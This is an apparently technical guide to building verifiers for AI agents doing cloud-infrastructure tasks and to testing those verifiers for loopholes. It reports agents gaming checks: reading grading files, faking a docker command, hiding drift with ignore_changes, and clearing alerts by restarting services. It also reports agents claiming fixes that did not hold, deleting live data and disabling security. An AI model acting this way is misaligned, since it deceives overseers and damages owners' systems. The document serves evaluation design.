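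NSync's main remedy is a tool called the drift report. It runs a similar comparison but lists only the resources that have drifted, along with the place in the files where each one is declared. Yang and colleagues removed parts of NSync one at a time and ran the live-score cases again:

| Version | Pass@3 on live-score |
|---|---|
| Full NSync | 98% |
| Without condensing the log first | 98% |
| Without notes from earlier cases | 93% |
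| Without the step in which the agent reviews its own edits | 81% |
| Without the drift report | 60% |
| Baseline agent | 57% |

Without the drift report, NSync did hardly better than the baseline, even though it still had its notes and the review step. Condensing the log made no difference to accuracy, but it reduced the text the model had to process by about 23 percent. These results come from one project and one model, and a current model might perform much better with a raw plan.

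The drift report also gives the agent feedback that closely resembles the grade. Using it is fair, since any engineer can run a plan, and the baseline could too. But the agent can keep editing until the comparison shows no differences, so a high score is weak evidence about any quality of the files that a plan doesn't check.

Judging by the percentages, NSync failed only about nine of the 372 cases on all three attempts. Yang and colleagues found that the remaining failures typically involved imports, like the log filter whose identifier the agent wrote with its two names in the wrong order. They suggest giving the agent the exact format for each type of resource. According to HashiCorp's reference, newer versions of Terraform also let the file give each part of a resource's identity under its own label, instead of using a single identifier. Where the provider supports this, the order of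 the parts shouldn't matter.

### The score for doing nothing

An agent that never edits anything would still score 34 percent, because 127 of the 372 cases require no change. Yang and colleagues report results by project and by the number of calls that changed something, but they don't report the no-change cases separately.

The baseline's published overall score of 71 percent matches the simple average of its scores on the five projects, which gives the 18 mega-mesh cases as much weight as the 103 ssm3 cases. An agent that does nothing scores 34 percent when every case counts equally, but 28 percent by this average, because mega-mesh has no no-change cases. The published overall scores should therefore be compared with 28 percent.

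The floor can hide how well an agent handles real drift. The project percentages imply that the baseline solved about 269 of the 372 cases. If those included every no-change case, it solved only 142 of the 245 cases that needed an edit, or 58 percent. On flask it may have solved as few as 20 of 54. The same calculation for NSync gives 236 of 245, or 96 percent. These are lower limits, since an agent that failed some no-change cases must have solved more of the others to reach the same total. Still, they suggest that the benefit of NSync's tools on real drift could be larger than the headline gap of 26 points.

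The baseline's characteristic mistake is to apply the old files without editing them, and this may have helped it pass no-change cases, where leaving the files unedited is correct. Pass@3 is also lenient in these cases, because an agent that makes a needless edit in two of three attempts still passes. In a company, those two edits would go to a colleague for review or, worse, straight into use.

A builder should publish two scores, one for the share of needed changes that the agent recorded correctly and one for the share of no-change cases that it left alone on the first attempt. The builder should also run the whole benchmark with a program that does nothing. If that program passes any case that needs a change, the verifier or the reset is faulty.

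### Good and bad files with the same plan

A plan checks whether the files match the deployed infrastructure, but not how they describe it. In the correct repair above, the second machine's subnet (the range of addresses it uses within the network) is `aws_subnet.main.id`, a reference to another block. If an agent wrote the subnet's actual identifier instead, such as `subnet-0a1b2c3d`, the plan would still be empty. But AWS assigns a new identifier each time someone deploys the project, so the hard-coded version would fail in a new account. Yang and colleagues criticise "lifting" tools, which write Terraform files for existing infrastructure from scratch, for hard-coding identifiers, but their verifier doesn't penalise it. A builder can easily catch most cases by searching the agent's new lines for identifiers that appear in the state file, excluding the import blocks, where such identifiers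 belong.

Poor structure is harder to detect. One handmade change to live-score makes several functions keep their logs for 30 days instead of 14. An agent might change one shared setting or write the number 30 in many places. Both would pass, but the first would make the period much easier to change later. Comparing the size of the agent's edit with that of the mutation gives a rough warning, and a person or a judging model can then read the unusually long edits.

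### Differences that a plan ignores

Terraform doesn't track everything about the resources it manages. HashiCorp's older guide, *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, gives the example of installing software on a virtual machine. This doesn't change the machine's settings in AWS, so the plan stays the same. Finding out whether the software works requires testing the system's behaviour.

Changes to some settings also don't appear in the plan if the files leave those settings out. *Inconsistent Drift Detection for SQS redrive_policy*, a user's report on HashiCorp's forum, describes a message queue linked to a second queue that collects failed messages. The user imported the main queue without declaring the link in the files, and Terraform ignored later changes to the link. For a database table, the same user found that Terraform did report a change to an undeclared setting. An agent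 that imported such a queue without the link could therefore pass, although anyone who rebuilt the queue from its files would lose the link. A benchmark builder can find these settings by deleting one at a time from the mutated files and seeing which deletions leave the plan empty. Those settings need a separate check through AWS's own interfaces.

The files can also make Terraform ignore a difference, using an instruction called `ignore_changes`. In an example from HashiCorp's older guide, the files specify a new disk image for a machine but apply `ignore_changes` to that setting. The plan reports no changes, even though the real machine still uses the old image. An agent could use the same instruction to hide the firewall rule it failed to record. The verifier shouldn't forbid the instruction altogether, because it has legitimate uses, such as when another program adjusts a setting automatically.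 It can instead reject any use that is absent from both the original and the mutated files, or remove the new instruction and run the plan again.

The comparison can also miss resources created as side effects. For example, AWS may create a log group the first time a function runs, and the ground-truth state won't list it unless the mutated files declared it. An agent that leaves out the log group passes, but a strict verifier could count it as a mistake if a more thorough agent imports it, because the plan then contains an extra import. Terraform can now help a builder look for these resources. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* describes queries that return resources Terraform doesn't manage, and HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* shows one that finds running machines in one region with a particular tag. Each query covers a single type of resource, so the builder still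 has to decide which types to look for.

### Right answers that may fail

The verifier can also reject a repair that is as good as the reference, for example one that declares firewall rules separately instead of inside the firewall's block. In *Security Groups in Terraform* (2017), a decision record for the UK government's GOV.UK site, engineers compared the two styles and chose separate rules. Rules inside the block stay close to their firewall and take less text, but separate rules let Terraform change one without touching the rest.

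If an agent makes the same choice for the small project, it moves the rules for ports 443 and 22 out of the firewall's block and writes an import block for each. The firewall in AWS doesn't change, but the plan against the ground-truth state now lists two imports. The repair could pass under the criterion in Yang and colleagues' method section, if the verifier counts those imports as required, but it fails under the one in their appendix. A moved block can't help, because the ground-truth state has no separate rules to rename, and HashiCorp notes that Terraform usually can't turn one type of resource into another.

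The builder can tell the agent to keep the project's existing style, which is reasonable advice for a small repair and makes the strict verdict fair. Another option is to accept any import whose identifier refers to something that exists in the mutated infrastructure, provided the plan proposes no other action. The builder then has to read the rejected repairs from a trial run to find out which alternative designs agents produce.

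A harder disagreement is over whether the files should record a change at all. Both the drift report and the verifier treat every lasting change as one to keep. One of the handmade changes to live-score removes the login check from its notification addresses. To pass, the agent has to delete the check from the files too, which makes the security hole permanent. An agent that left the check in place and warned the engineers would fail, although many engineers would prefer that response. Yang and colleagues leave distinguishing wanted from unwanted drift to future work. Until a benchmark makes that distinction, a builder can either drop the mutations that a careful engineer would question or state in the instruction that the owner has approved every change.

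## Checking behaviour, durability and written diagnoses

Comparing an agent's work with a saved state suits drift tasks, because the builder knows what the files should describe. Repair tasks can have more than one correct solution. If a web service can't reach its database because the builder changed a port number, the agent could restore the old number or configure the other side to use the new one. Both repairs work, but a strict comparison would reject the second. Builders of repair benchmarks therefore test how the system behaves after the agent stops, and some also grade the agent's explanation of what went wrong.

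### Is the fault gone, and do requests succeed?

An agent in SREGym submits a written diagnosis and then declares the repair finished, which starts a verifier that Clark and colleagues wrote for that problem. The verifier checks whether the injected fault is gone and whether the system is healthy again, using the share of user requests that succeed and the condition of the application's programs and the cluster.

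Either check alone would let bad repairs through. In the hotel-booking problem described earlier, an agent can correct the retry settings and still leave the application overloaded until somebody restarts it. If an agent restarts a program without correcting its settings, requests can succeed for a while even though the fault is still there. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting programs "solves" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench because it clears the alert. In their demonstration paper, they give this as the reason for reading the state of the system instead of its alerts.

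The requests also have to reach the broken part. One SREGym problem has two faults, one in a service that users depend on and one that keeps a monitoring service from starting. User requests would succeed as soon as the agent repaired the first, so the builder needs a separate check for the second. The check for the fault should also accept other valid repairs. In the port example, it should test whether the two sides use the same port, whatever the number.

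### Watching the system after the agent stops

A single successful request is weak evidence that a repair will last. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported a fix after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. The benchmark's verifier rejected all 11 because it monitors the system for longer.

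Incident-Arena has 20 repair tasks on live applications, and each attempt must pass two gates. For the outcome gate, the verifier keeps sending traffic for 180 seconds after the agent stops, and measures delays, errors and the share of requests that succeed. Fu and colleagues set the limits by measuring each healthy application before any agent ran. The 180 seconds begin at the start of a full traffic cycle, so an agent gains nothing by finishing when traffic is light.

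For the safety gate, the verifier restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only permitted settings.

Ten combinations of model and agent program made 3,000 attempts. Of these, 2,129 passed the outcome gate, but 990 of those failed the second gate, for safety. These counts are approximate because the published failure totals don't quite agree. On one task with two planted faults, all 150 attempts passed the outcome gate, but only 15 also passed the safety gate.

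Some of the rejected repairs may have been acceptable. Fu and colleagues recorded 439 failures in which the agent changed a setting outside the permitted list or limits. In 261 of these, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, which is hard to defend. But in 70, it changed a neighbouring setting in the right part, and an engineer might accept some of those changes. A builder who uses such a list should review these cases in a trial run and add any sound alternatives to the list.

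Starting the measurement as soon as the agent stops also penalises repairs that need time to work. In 340 attempts, the agent made every change in the reference solution, left nothing unsafe behind and still failed the outcome gate. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had already left duplicate records or a backlog that the agent never cleared. Fu and colleagues count both as failures because they think an agent should confirm recovery before it reports that it has finished. A builder who wants to grade only the repair can wait a few minutes before measuring. The slow recoveries would then pass, but most of the attempts with uncleared damage would still fail.

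### InfraBench's four gates

Gao and colleagues designed InfraBench's verifiers around the life of a system after a repair. Their framework has four gates, and each task uses those that suit it:

- The immediate gate checks the system when the agent stops.
- The live gate keeps a workload or regular probes running, to catch a service that degrades slowly or drifts from its settings.
- The restart gate restarts the system and checks it again.
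- The decommission gate checks the system when the benchmark takes it down.

The restart gate catches repairs that exist only in a running system's memory, such as a change to a network setting that an agent makes with a command but never saves to a configuration file.

Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent program and model on the 12 tasks, three times each, for 648 attempts. They then sorted the verifiers' individual checks into three groups.

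| Group | What the checks test | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The repair works, the service responds and the data is consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a fresh application of the configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | No incident records, leftover packages or outdated settings remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three rows come from different mixtures of tasks, so the fall from 91.5 to 38.9 percent doesn't follow the same attempts through three stages. Two tasks supply all the cleanup checks. One involves a job scheduler's settings and accounts for 432 of the 486 results; agents passed 188 of those 432. The other is the Pelican incident described earlier, in which agents cleared the marker for the open incident in 1 of 54 attempts. The durability figure also draws on a narrow set of checks, since three checks,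 each run in all 54 attempts at a task, would produce 162 results.

The tasks also ran on a research testbed rather than a commercial cloud. Even so, the results show that good agents can restore a service but leave obvious duties undone. All 18 combinations left some cleanup unfinished in at least one attempt.

A cleanup check is fair only if the agent could have known that the cleanup was required. An engineer at the computing centre would know that an incident stays open until somebody clears its marker, but an agent may not. Builders should state such duties in the instruction or in documents the agent can find. Otherwise, the check measures whether the agent guessed the local rules.

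An agent can also destroy the data it was supposed to save while restoring a service. In tasks with the Cassandra database, which keeps copies of its data on several machines, some agents deleted live copies or wiped a machine to make it rejoin the cluster. The cluster may look healthy afterwards, so the builder has to record the data beforehand and compare it with what remains to detect the loss. Other shortcuts weaken the system without harming the data. In a task to set up a storage cluster, two of the combinations broadly disabled a security system to get past a single obstacle. A verifier catches this only if the builder included a check for it. Otherwise, somebody has to review the log of commands.

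### Grading a written diagnosis

A working repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. Agents in SREGym repaired between 22 and 62 percent of the problems they had misdiagnosed, often by applying a familiar remedy for the symptom. The builder therefore has to grade text to check the agent's diagnosis, as well as for tasks that require only an explanation, such as the failed-stack task in aws-bench.

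Earlier benchmarks compared the agent's answer with a fixed label, such as the name of a service. According to Clark and colleagues, agents often failed because they worded a correct answer differently. SREGym instead uses a judging model, which receives the true cause and the agent's diagnosis. To limit the model's discretion, SREGym has it answer nine yes-or-no questions, three for each of three dimensions, and support every answer with evidence.

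An invented example shows how the scoring works. The builder has changed the port of a social network's user service from 9090 to 9999, which also stops the service that publishes posts. Agent A writes that the user service has the wrong port, so requests to it fail. Agent B writes the same but also blames the failure on too little memory in the user service's database, although that database is healthy.

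| Dimension | Question, shortened | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Does it name the component where the fault began? | Yes | Yes |
| Localisation | Does it separate that component from those that failed as a result? | Yes | Yes |
| Localisation | Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? | Yes | No |
| Characterisation | Does it identify what was done, such as a wrong port? | Yes | Yes |
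| Characterisation | Does it give concrete details, such as the wrong value? | No | No |
| Characterisation | Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? | Yes | No |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming components that played no part? | Yes | No |
| Scope | Does it include every component that contributed or suffered? | No | No |
| Scope | Does it describe the effects correctly? | Yes | Yes |

The score for each dimension is its share of yes answers, and the total is the average of the three:

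```
S = (s1 + s2 + s3) / 3

A: (3/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 7/9
B: (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9
```

A diagnosis passes if it scores at least 7/9, so A passes and B fails. Clark and colleagues chose this threshold because a diagnosis that gets nothing right in one dimension can score at most 6/9.

The example also shows that the checklist penalises false blame more than missing detail. Several questions overlap, so B fails three of them for one false claim, whereas a diagnosis that leaves out the port number fails only one. Being strict about false blame is sensible when the next step is a repair, since an engineer who believed B would alter a healthy database. But if a task is mainly about finding an exact value, such as which addresses a firewall admits, a diagnosis could pass without it, so the builder should make the question about that value compulsory.

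Scoring each dimension separately helps to locate an agent's mistake. In the problem with a failing disk, none of nine attempts scored above 0.22 (two yes answers out of nine), and all scored zero for characterisation. The agents saw the read errors but blamed the software for handling them badly, and none suggested examining the disk.

To test the judge, Clark and colleagues had an expert independently grade 100 diagnoses. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

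| Graders compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (SREGym's judge) and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

A kappa of 0.90 is very good. Clark and colleagues conclude from the close agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge. But those two models agreed with each other more than either did with the expert, so they probably shared some errors. Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.4 would have changed 12 of the 100 verdicts, so anyone who changes a benchmark's judge should regrade the old answers. Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the agents it judged, and a breakdown of the disagreements by agent would show whether it favoured them.

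Some builders don't use a judge. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent file a report naming the faulty service and the file or setting responsible, and a program checks both for an exact match. This gives the same verdict every time, but it works only if each fault has one unambiguous name. Fu and colleagues tried matching text patterns, found that it broke too easily, and decided to grade only the repair.

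### Breaking the code to check the agent's tests

Some tasks require the agent to write a test script. In Imbue's *Keystone-Eval* (2026), the agent receives one of nearly 200 software projects and must write a recipe for a container in which the project runs, along with a script that runs all the project's tests. Many different recipes would be correct. Checking that the container builds and the script reports success is not enough, because a script that tests nothing also reports success.

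Imbue therefore prepares up to 20 broken variants of each project and runs the agent's script on all of them. For what Imbue calls a mutation win, the script has to do three things:

1. It passes on the original code.
2. It fails on as many broken variants as any model's script managed to catch.
3. It passes again once Imbue has restored the original code.

The last condition rules out a script that fails permanently after the first change. The second condition catches scripts that test the wrong copy of the code. On the numerical library NumPy, Claude Opus 4.6's script reused parts it had compiled earlier, so 48,968 tests passed on code that Imbue had broken. GPT-5.4's script rebuilt the library each time and caught all 20 variants.

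This check reversed the order of the two best models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a container and a passing script for 93 percent of the projects, against 85 percent for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had mutation wins on 75 percent of the projects, and Claude on 58 percent.

Imbue uses the best model's result as the bar because a project's own tests don't detect every fault, so nobody knows in advance how many variants a perfect script would catch. The drawback is that the bar depends on which models are tested. If all the models miss the same variants, none loses points for it, and adding a stronger model can lower the others' scores. Having people write a reference script for each project would give a fixed bar but would take much more work.

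Broken variants also don't reveal every kind of cheating. Three of one project's tests run code in a Docker container, which wasn't possible in Imbue's environment. GPT-5.4 wrote a fake `docker` command that ran the code directly, so those tests passed without testing Docker. Its script still caught 11 of the 20 broken variants. Claude openly skipped the three tests, and its script caught none.

The same method suits infrastructure tasks where the agent sets up a safeguard. If the task is to write an alarm for unwanted firewall rules, the benchmark builder can open port 22, confirm that the alarm goes off, close the port and confirm that the alarm clears. For a backup, the builder can delete some data and try to restore it.

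### Matching the verifier to the task

| What the agent has to do | Main check | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Update files after drift | A plan against the ground-truth state | Settings that a plan ignores |
| Repair a running system | The fault is gone and requests succeed | Restart, preserved data, unrelated changes |
| Build a new service | Requests to the deployed service | Restart, permissions, leftovers after removal |
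| Explain a fault | Exact answers where the fault has one clear name, otherwise a checklist | A sample graded by people |
| Write a test, alarm or backup | Break the system, then restore it | False alarms on a healthy system |

A strict check should decide the result, even if checks that take less compute run first. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of hidden tests to grade agents that set up machine-learning software. The tests start with a search for missing libraries and end with a run across several graphics processors. The search takes little compute, but it can't detect when the hardware doesn't support the installed version of a library. The best agent passed the multi-processor test on only 37.5 percent of the projects that allow it.

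The length of the observation period should depend on the fault. Three minutes is enough for a stall that returns every minute, but waiting won't expose a certificate that expires next month. Setting off the trigger on purpose, as Incident-Arena does, is usually quicker than waiting for it, and on a live account it is also cheaper.

### When partial credit misleads

A verifier with several checks can award points for each one. These partial scores help developers see which part of an agent is improving and distinguish between weak agents that rarely finish a task. Used as the main score, however, they can make an agent look more dependable than it is, so anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it finishes a task perfectly. InfraBench's best combination, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, had a mean score of 89.2 percent but finished only 28 of its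 36 attempts (77.8 percent) perfectly.

The mean also depends on how the builder weighs the checks. Gao and colleagues give each check a weight of 1.1 minus the share of attempts that passed it, so a check that every attempt passes counts for 0.1 and one that none passes counts for 1.1. In their example, an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53 instead of 0.875. This stops agents from scoring high on easy checks alone, but a rarely passed check isn't necessarily important. Strong attempts at the Pelican incident passed 14 of 15 checks, missing only the incident marker. Several leading combinations averaged 0.50 on that task, so the marker apparently counted for as much as the other 14 checks together, including whether the service was restored. Gao and colleagues have frozen the weights, which keeps later scores comparable, but the weights will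 continue to reflect which checks the first 18 combinations passed.

In SRE-Marathon, an agent can earn a substantial share of the points while repairing few or no faults. Agents look after a live application while about sixty faults arrive over an hour. For each fault, they earn a third of a point for grouping its alerts correctly, another third for also naming the cause, and the last third for repairing it as well. One method grouped the alerts correctly for 76.8 percent of the faults and scored 25.6 out of 100, although it named no causes and made no repairs. The best method scored 41.3 while repairing 1.7 percent of the faults. Tian and colleagues publish the rates for all three stages, so readers can see how few faults were repaired, but a leaderboard that showed only the total would hide this.

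Checks that something has survived, such as customer data or a neighbouring service, shouldn't earn points, because an agent that does nothing passes them. A builder can instead require every attempt to pass them. Points suit tasks whose parts are useful separately, such as fixing ten unrelated tagging errors, but they suit repairs of problems with several causes much less well. On Incident-Arena's tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts. Only 15 of those attempts passed, although the agent declared the job complete in 549 of them.

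## Testing the verifier for errors and loopholes

One mistake in a verifier can change the scores of every agent it grades. In aws-bench's failed-stack task, a wrong reference answer made most of the passes undeserved.

### A reference answer that AWS would not accept

In the task described earlier, the agent must explain in writing why a stack update failed and how to continue. A judging model compares the agent's answer with the reference answer.

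The reference answer gives the correct cause, but its recovery step does not apply to this stack. The step is to run `continue-update-rollback` and list the two broken aliases under `--resources-to-skip`. According to AWS's *ContinueUpdateRollback*, this command resumes a failed rollback on a stack with the status `UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED`, and the option can skip only resources that failed because of a rollback. The setup script switched rollback off, so no rollback began, and the stack's status is `UPDATE_FAILED`.

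AWS's *Choose how to handle failures when provisioning resources* lists three options for a stack in that status. Retrying is meant for problems outside the template, such as a missing permission, so it wouldn't help here. The engineer can instead update the stack with a corrected template, with rollback still off. The engineer can also roll the stack back to its last stable state and then deploy the corrected template. AWS's *rollback-stack* confirms that the rollback command accepts a stack in `UPDATE_FAILED`.

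Classmethod gave the task to 17 models three times each, and 12 of the 51 answers passed. It then searched every answer for a recovery command that AWS accepts when a stack has the status this one actually had.

| Verdict | Usable command | No usable command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Failed | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Total | 10 | 41 | 51 |

The verdict depended almost entirely on whether an answer included the `--resources-to-skip` option, which appeared in 11 of the 12 passing answers and none of the failing ones. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all three times without giving a usable command, while Claude Opus 5 gave a usable command all three times but passed only once. In one of its failing answers, Claude Opus 5 explained why the command in the reference answer doesn't apply to this stack.

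The judge made these mistakes because it received only the agent's answer and the reference answer. Its marking instructions, which 21 tasks share, require it to fail any fix that wouldn't work. But without the stack's status, it could apply that rule only by comparing the fix with the reference answer. Giving the judge the status would help only if the instructions also covered what to do when the status and the reference answer conflict.

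The count of usable answers is rough because Classmethod matched text without running any of the commands. Its search would miss an answer that described the right option in words, and would count one that mentioned the right command amid bad advice. Classmethod also tested only one of aws-bench's 134 tasks this way, in a simplified single-account setup with its own judge. These simplifications don't explain the error, because the reference answer and the setup script both come from the official dataset.

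The same kind of judging worked better on the task described earlier about a network's traffic records. In Classmethod's *I Checked Why the Pass/Fail Results Differed Across 17 Kiro CLI Models* (2026), 22 of 51 answers passed, and a review overturned none of the verdicts. The passing answers named the two unused log groups that made the records seem to have several destinations.

Six of the failing answers named an unrelated log group that happened to exist in Classmethod's account. The judge had no access to the account, so it could not check that the log group was there. Such a judge can therefore make mistakes if the reference answer or the account differs from what the builder assumed.

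Running the reference command once on the broken stack would have exposed the error in the failed-stack task.

### Passing runs that change too much

A verifier that reads the system's real state can still pass bad work, especially when an agent completes the task but also does something nobody asked for. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for such cases in two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for everyday tasks such as making payments and playing music. In WorkArena, they fill in forms on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle internal requests.

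Abrich's method applies mutation testing to the verifier:

1. Take the benchmark's reference solution, which passes.
2. Edit it to leave out some work, write a wrong value or add an unrequested change.
3. Run the edited version through the benchmark's normal actions.
4. Inspect the resulting data with separate queries.
5. Run the benchmark's own verifier and compare its verdict with the data.

The separate inspection is necessary because some edits do no harm. Repeating the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks produced 39 passes, but in 33 of those passes the repeat added no recorded change to the data. Abrich counts a pass as wrong only if the inspection confirms that the edit did harm.

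| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | Rejected 168 of 168 | Rejected 84 of 93; the other 9 edits were harmless |
| Unrequested change | 6 confirmed wrong passes in 48 runs | 36 confirmed wrong passes in 36 runs |

One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The edited run sends one request twice, and the verifier passes the run. The tests use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original, and no test checks the number of requests.

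WorkArena checks for unrequested changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier reads it. Abrich also ran the verifier after every field entry, as the benchmark does for agents that take one action at a time. The verifier then caught most of the extra edits, but still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last.

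Both faults were easy to fix. Tests that also counted the new records rejected all six AppWorld duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. In WorkArena, storing the flag outside the page led the verifier to reject all 12 edited runs and accept all 12 correct ones.

These numbers don't show how often verifiers make such mistakes. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so they target suspected weaknesses. More than half of the planned WorkArena comparisons could not be completed. Abrich also runs a company whose tools check whether automated actions had their intended effect.

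Agents sometimes produce duplicates on their own. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, some because the checks for those tasks counted the requests.

Another way to test a verifier is to edit the saved end state without running any actions. Abrich describes an August 2026 study by Sun that did this in three benchmarks, including AppWorld. The benchmarks' verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and the ten they missed all changed something outside the task.

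The same fault could easily occur on a cloud account. Suppose an agent has to create a virtual machine, receives no reply to its first request and sends another. The account may now have two machines. A verifier that checks only for a running machine with the right settings will pass the agent, even though the owner is paying for both. The verifier should count the machines and compare the rest of the account with a list made before the agent started.

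### Restart loops and missing requirements

A verifier with weak checks can also pass an agent that has learned nothing about the fault. The restart loop mentioned earlier clears 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems (44 percent) without investigating anything. Clark and colleagues take this figure from an earlier paper on Stratus, one of the agents they tested.

Real agents also restart applications often. In SREGym, between 29 and 40 percent of the commands that Claude Code and Codex used to change the cluster were of a type that restarts applications. A restart can be a proper part of a repair, so this doesn't show that the agents were exploiting a loophole. But because restarts are so common, a builder should run a restart script on every repair task. If the script passes, the verifier needs to check the underlying fault.

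Other loopholes come from requirements that the builder never turned into tests. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for these. In each of the benchmark's 36 tasks, an agent has to reproduce a real change to an open-source project. The benchmark covers software used to train and run AI models, so the tasks don't involve managing cloud accounts.

The projects' own tests did not measure the savings from 13 of the 15 changes meant to save time, memory or network traffic. An agent could pass these tests by producing the right output without making the improvement.

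To find such gaps, Deng and colleagues have an agent list what each change must do. The agent then writes adversarial patches, which are deliberately wrong solutions that pass the official tests but violate a listed requirement, and hidden tests to catch them. For example, one change must send only the values that have altered since the last update. An adversarial patch sends 65,536 values when only 655 have altered, and the hidden test catches it by counting the values sent.

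The hidden tests have to pass the real solution three times in a row. They also have to reject the original code, every adversarial patch and a hollow patch, which includes all the new functions under the right names but makes each one raise an error when called.

Six models made one attempt at each task, for 216 submissions. Of these, 102 passed the official tests, but only 69 also passed the hidden tests. GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven tasks from one project, but passed the hidden tests as well on only three.

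Some of the 33 rejected submissions may have been acceptable, because the agent that writes an adversarial patch also records which promise the patch breaks, and no program confirms that the patch breaks it. The acceptance procedure includes only one correct solution, so it can't show whether the hidden tests would reject a different correct solution.

Stricter tests require more detailed instructions, so Deng and colleagues rewrote their instructions to describe every behaviour and interface the tests depend on. When they gave two models the projects' original descriptions instead, neither model solved any of the 19 tasks in that comparison.

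The builder can write adversarial solutions for a cloud task in the same way. If the task is to let a web server reach its database, one such solution opens the database to the whole internet. The server's requests succeed, so a test of the connection passes. The builder should also test that an outside machine can't connect, and state in the instruction that only the web server should have access.

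### Agents that reach the grading material

Even a correct verifier gives a misleading score if the agent can read its answers. Gao and colleagues intended to keep InfraBench's verifiers hidden, but their review of the agents' commands showed that this didn't always work. Using a judging model, they flagged 27 of the 16,511 commands recorded in 515 attempts as risky, and 22 of those 27 involved looking for or using grading material.

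These 22 commands came from 8 of the 18 combinations of agent program and model. Most listed the verifier's folders or collected its tests. One combination ran the grading script and read the files that held the scores. Nineteen of the commands were in one database-recovery task, the only one of the 12 tasks that runs in a container. The container may explain this, but agents may also have recognised the task, which was adapted from a public benchmark. Gao and colleagues don't report testing either explanation.

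All 27 flagged commands came from 16 attempts, so the problem affected few of the recorded runs. But the logs were incomplete, and for one combination they covered only 1 of 36 attempts. The review also screened the commands without fully checking each one, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that an attempt was clean.

Execution logs also showed that Classmethod's agent had read answer files before it was isolated. A builder who saves only the final answers could miss this.

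The program that creates the fault also needs protection from the agent. According to Clark and colleagues, the fault injectors in the ITBench and AIOpsLab benchmarks run as identifiable programs in the cluster, where an agent can find them and switch them off. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent behind a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the cluster's controls.

### A test routine

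A builder can find most of these faults before the first real evaluation by running a few scripted agents on every task. Suppose a web server can't reach its database because the builder changed the permitted port in a firewall rule from 5432 to 5433. The instruction is to restore the connection, preserve the data and give only the web server access to the database. The table lists the runs in the order to try them.

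| Run | What it does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Restores port 5432 in the rule | Pass |
| Do-nothing agent | Declares the repair finished | Fail |
| Destructive agent | Replaces the database with an empty one that the server can reach | Fail |
| First near miss | Restores the port but opens it to every address | Fail |
| Second near miss | Restores the port but leaves an unneeded machine running | Fail |
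| Alternative solution | Moves the database to port 5433 and updates the server's settings | Pass |

The builder should test the reference solution first, because a task that rejects it can't measure anything. The test should use a fresh deployment and the agent's credentials and time limit. Repeating it three times, as Deng and colleagues do, helps catch a verifier that gives different results on the same work. If the reference solution is a written answer, someone has to carry out its instructions on the broken system.

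The do-nothing agent should pass only cases that require no change, like those behind NSync's 34 percent floor. Another useful test is a hollow solution that creates all the resources named in the task but leaves them empty or disconnected. For a written diagnosis, the equivalent is an answer that only restates the problem.

A destructive agent tests whether the verifier checks that what the task was supposed to preserve is still intact. Besides replacing the database, the agent can restart every service or delete and recreate the whole project. Some of these actions may leave the system too damaged for the verifier to run. Gao and colleagues score such an attempt zero in InfraBench and retry only failures that occur before the agent starts.

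Nearly correct solutions usually reveal the most about a verifier. The builder can make them quickly from the reference solution by leaving out its last step, changing one value, repeating one request or adding an unrelated resource. The builder can also submit the correct solution to a similar task that differs in one value, which the verifier should reject. Abrich did this 118 times, and the verifiers rejected every submission.

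Deploying every near miss from scratch on a live account would be slow. The builder can instead apply the reference solution once, then for each near miss make one small change through the provider's command line, run the verifier and undo the change. This is close to editing a saved end state, so the builder should check that an agent could plausibly produce each state. The verifier also has to run at the same point as in a real attempt, because timing changed the verdicts in WorkArena.

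Testing many versions of one task adds little. Abrich compared variants that shared a template and a kind of edit, and all the variants agreed in 107 of 109 groups. A builder with a limited budget will learn more by varying the template and the kind of edit.

After testing the near misses, the builder should check that the verifier accepts correct solutions that differ from the reference. An engineer who hasn't seen the reference can solve the task, and trial runs with real agents may produce more solutions. For the failed-stack task, the test set should include both the corrected update and the rollback followed by a new deployment. The builder should grade this set again after every change to the verifier, because a new check that closes a loophole can also reject correct solutions.

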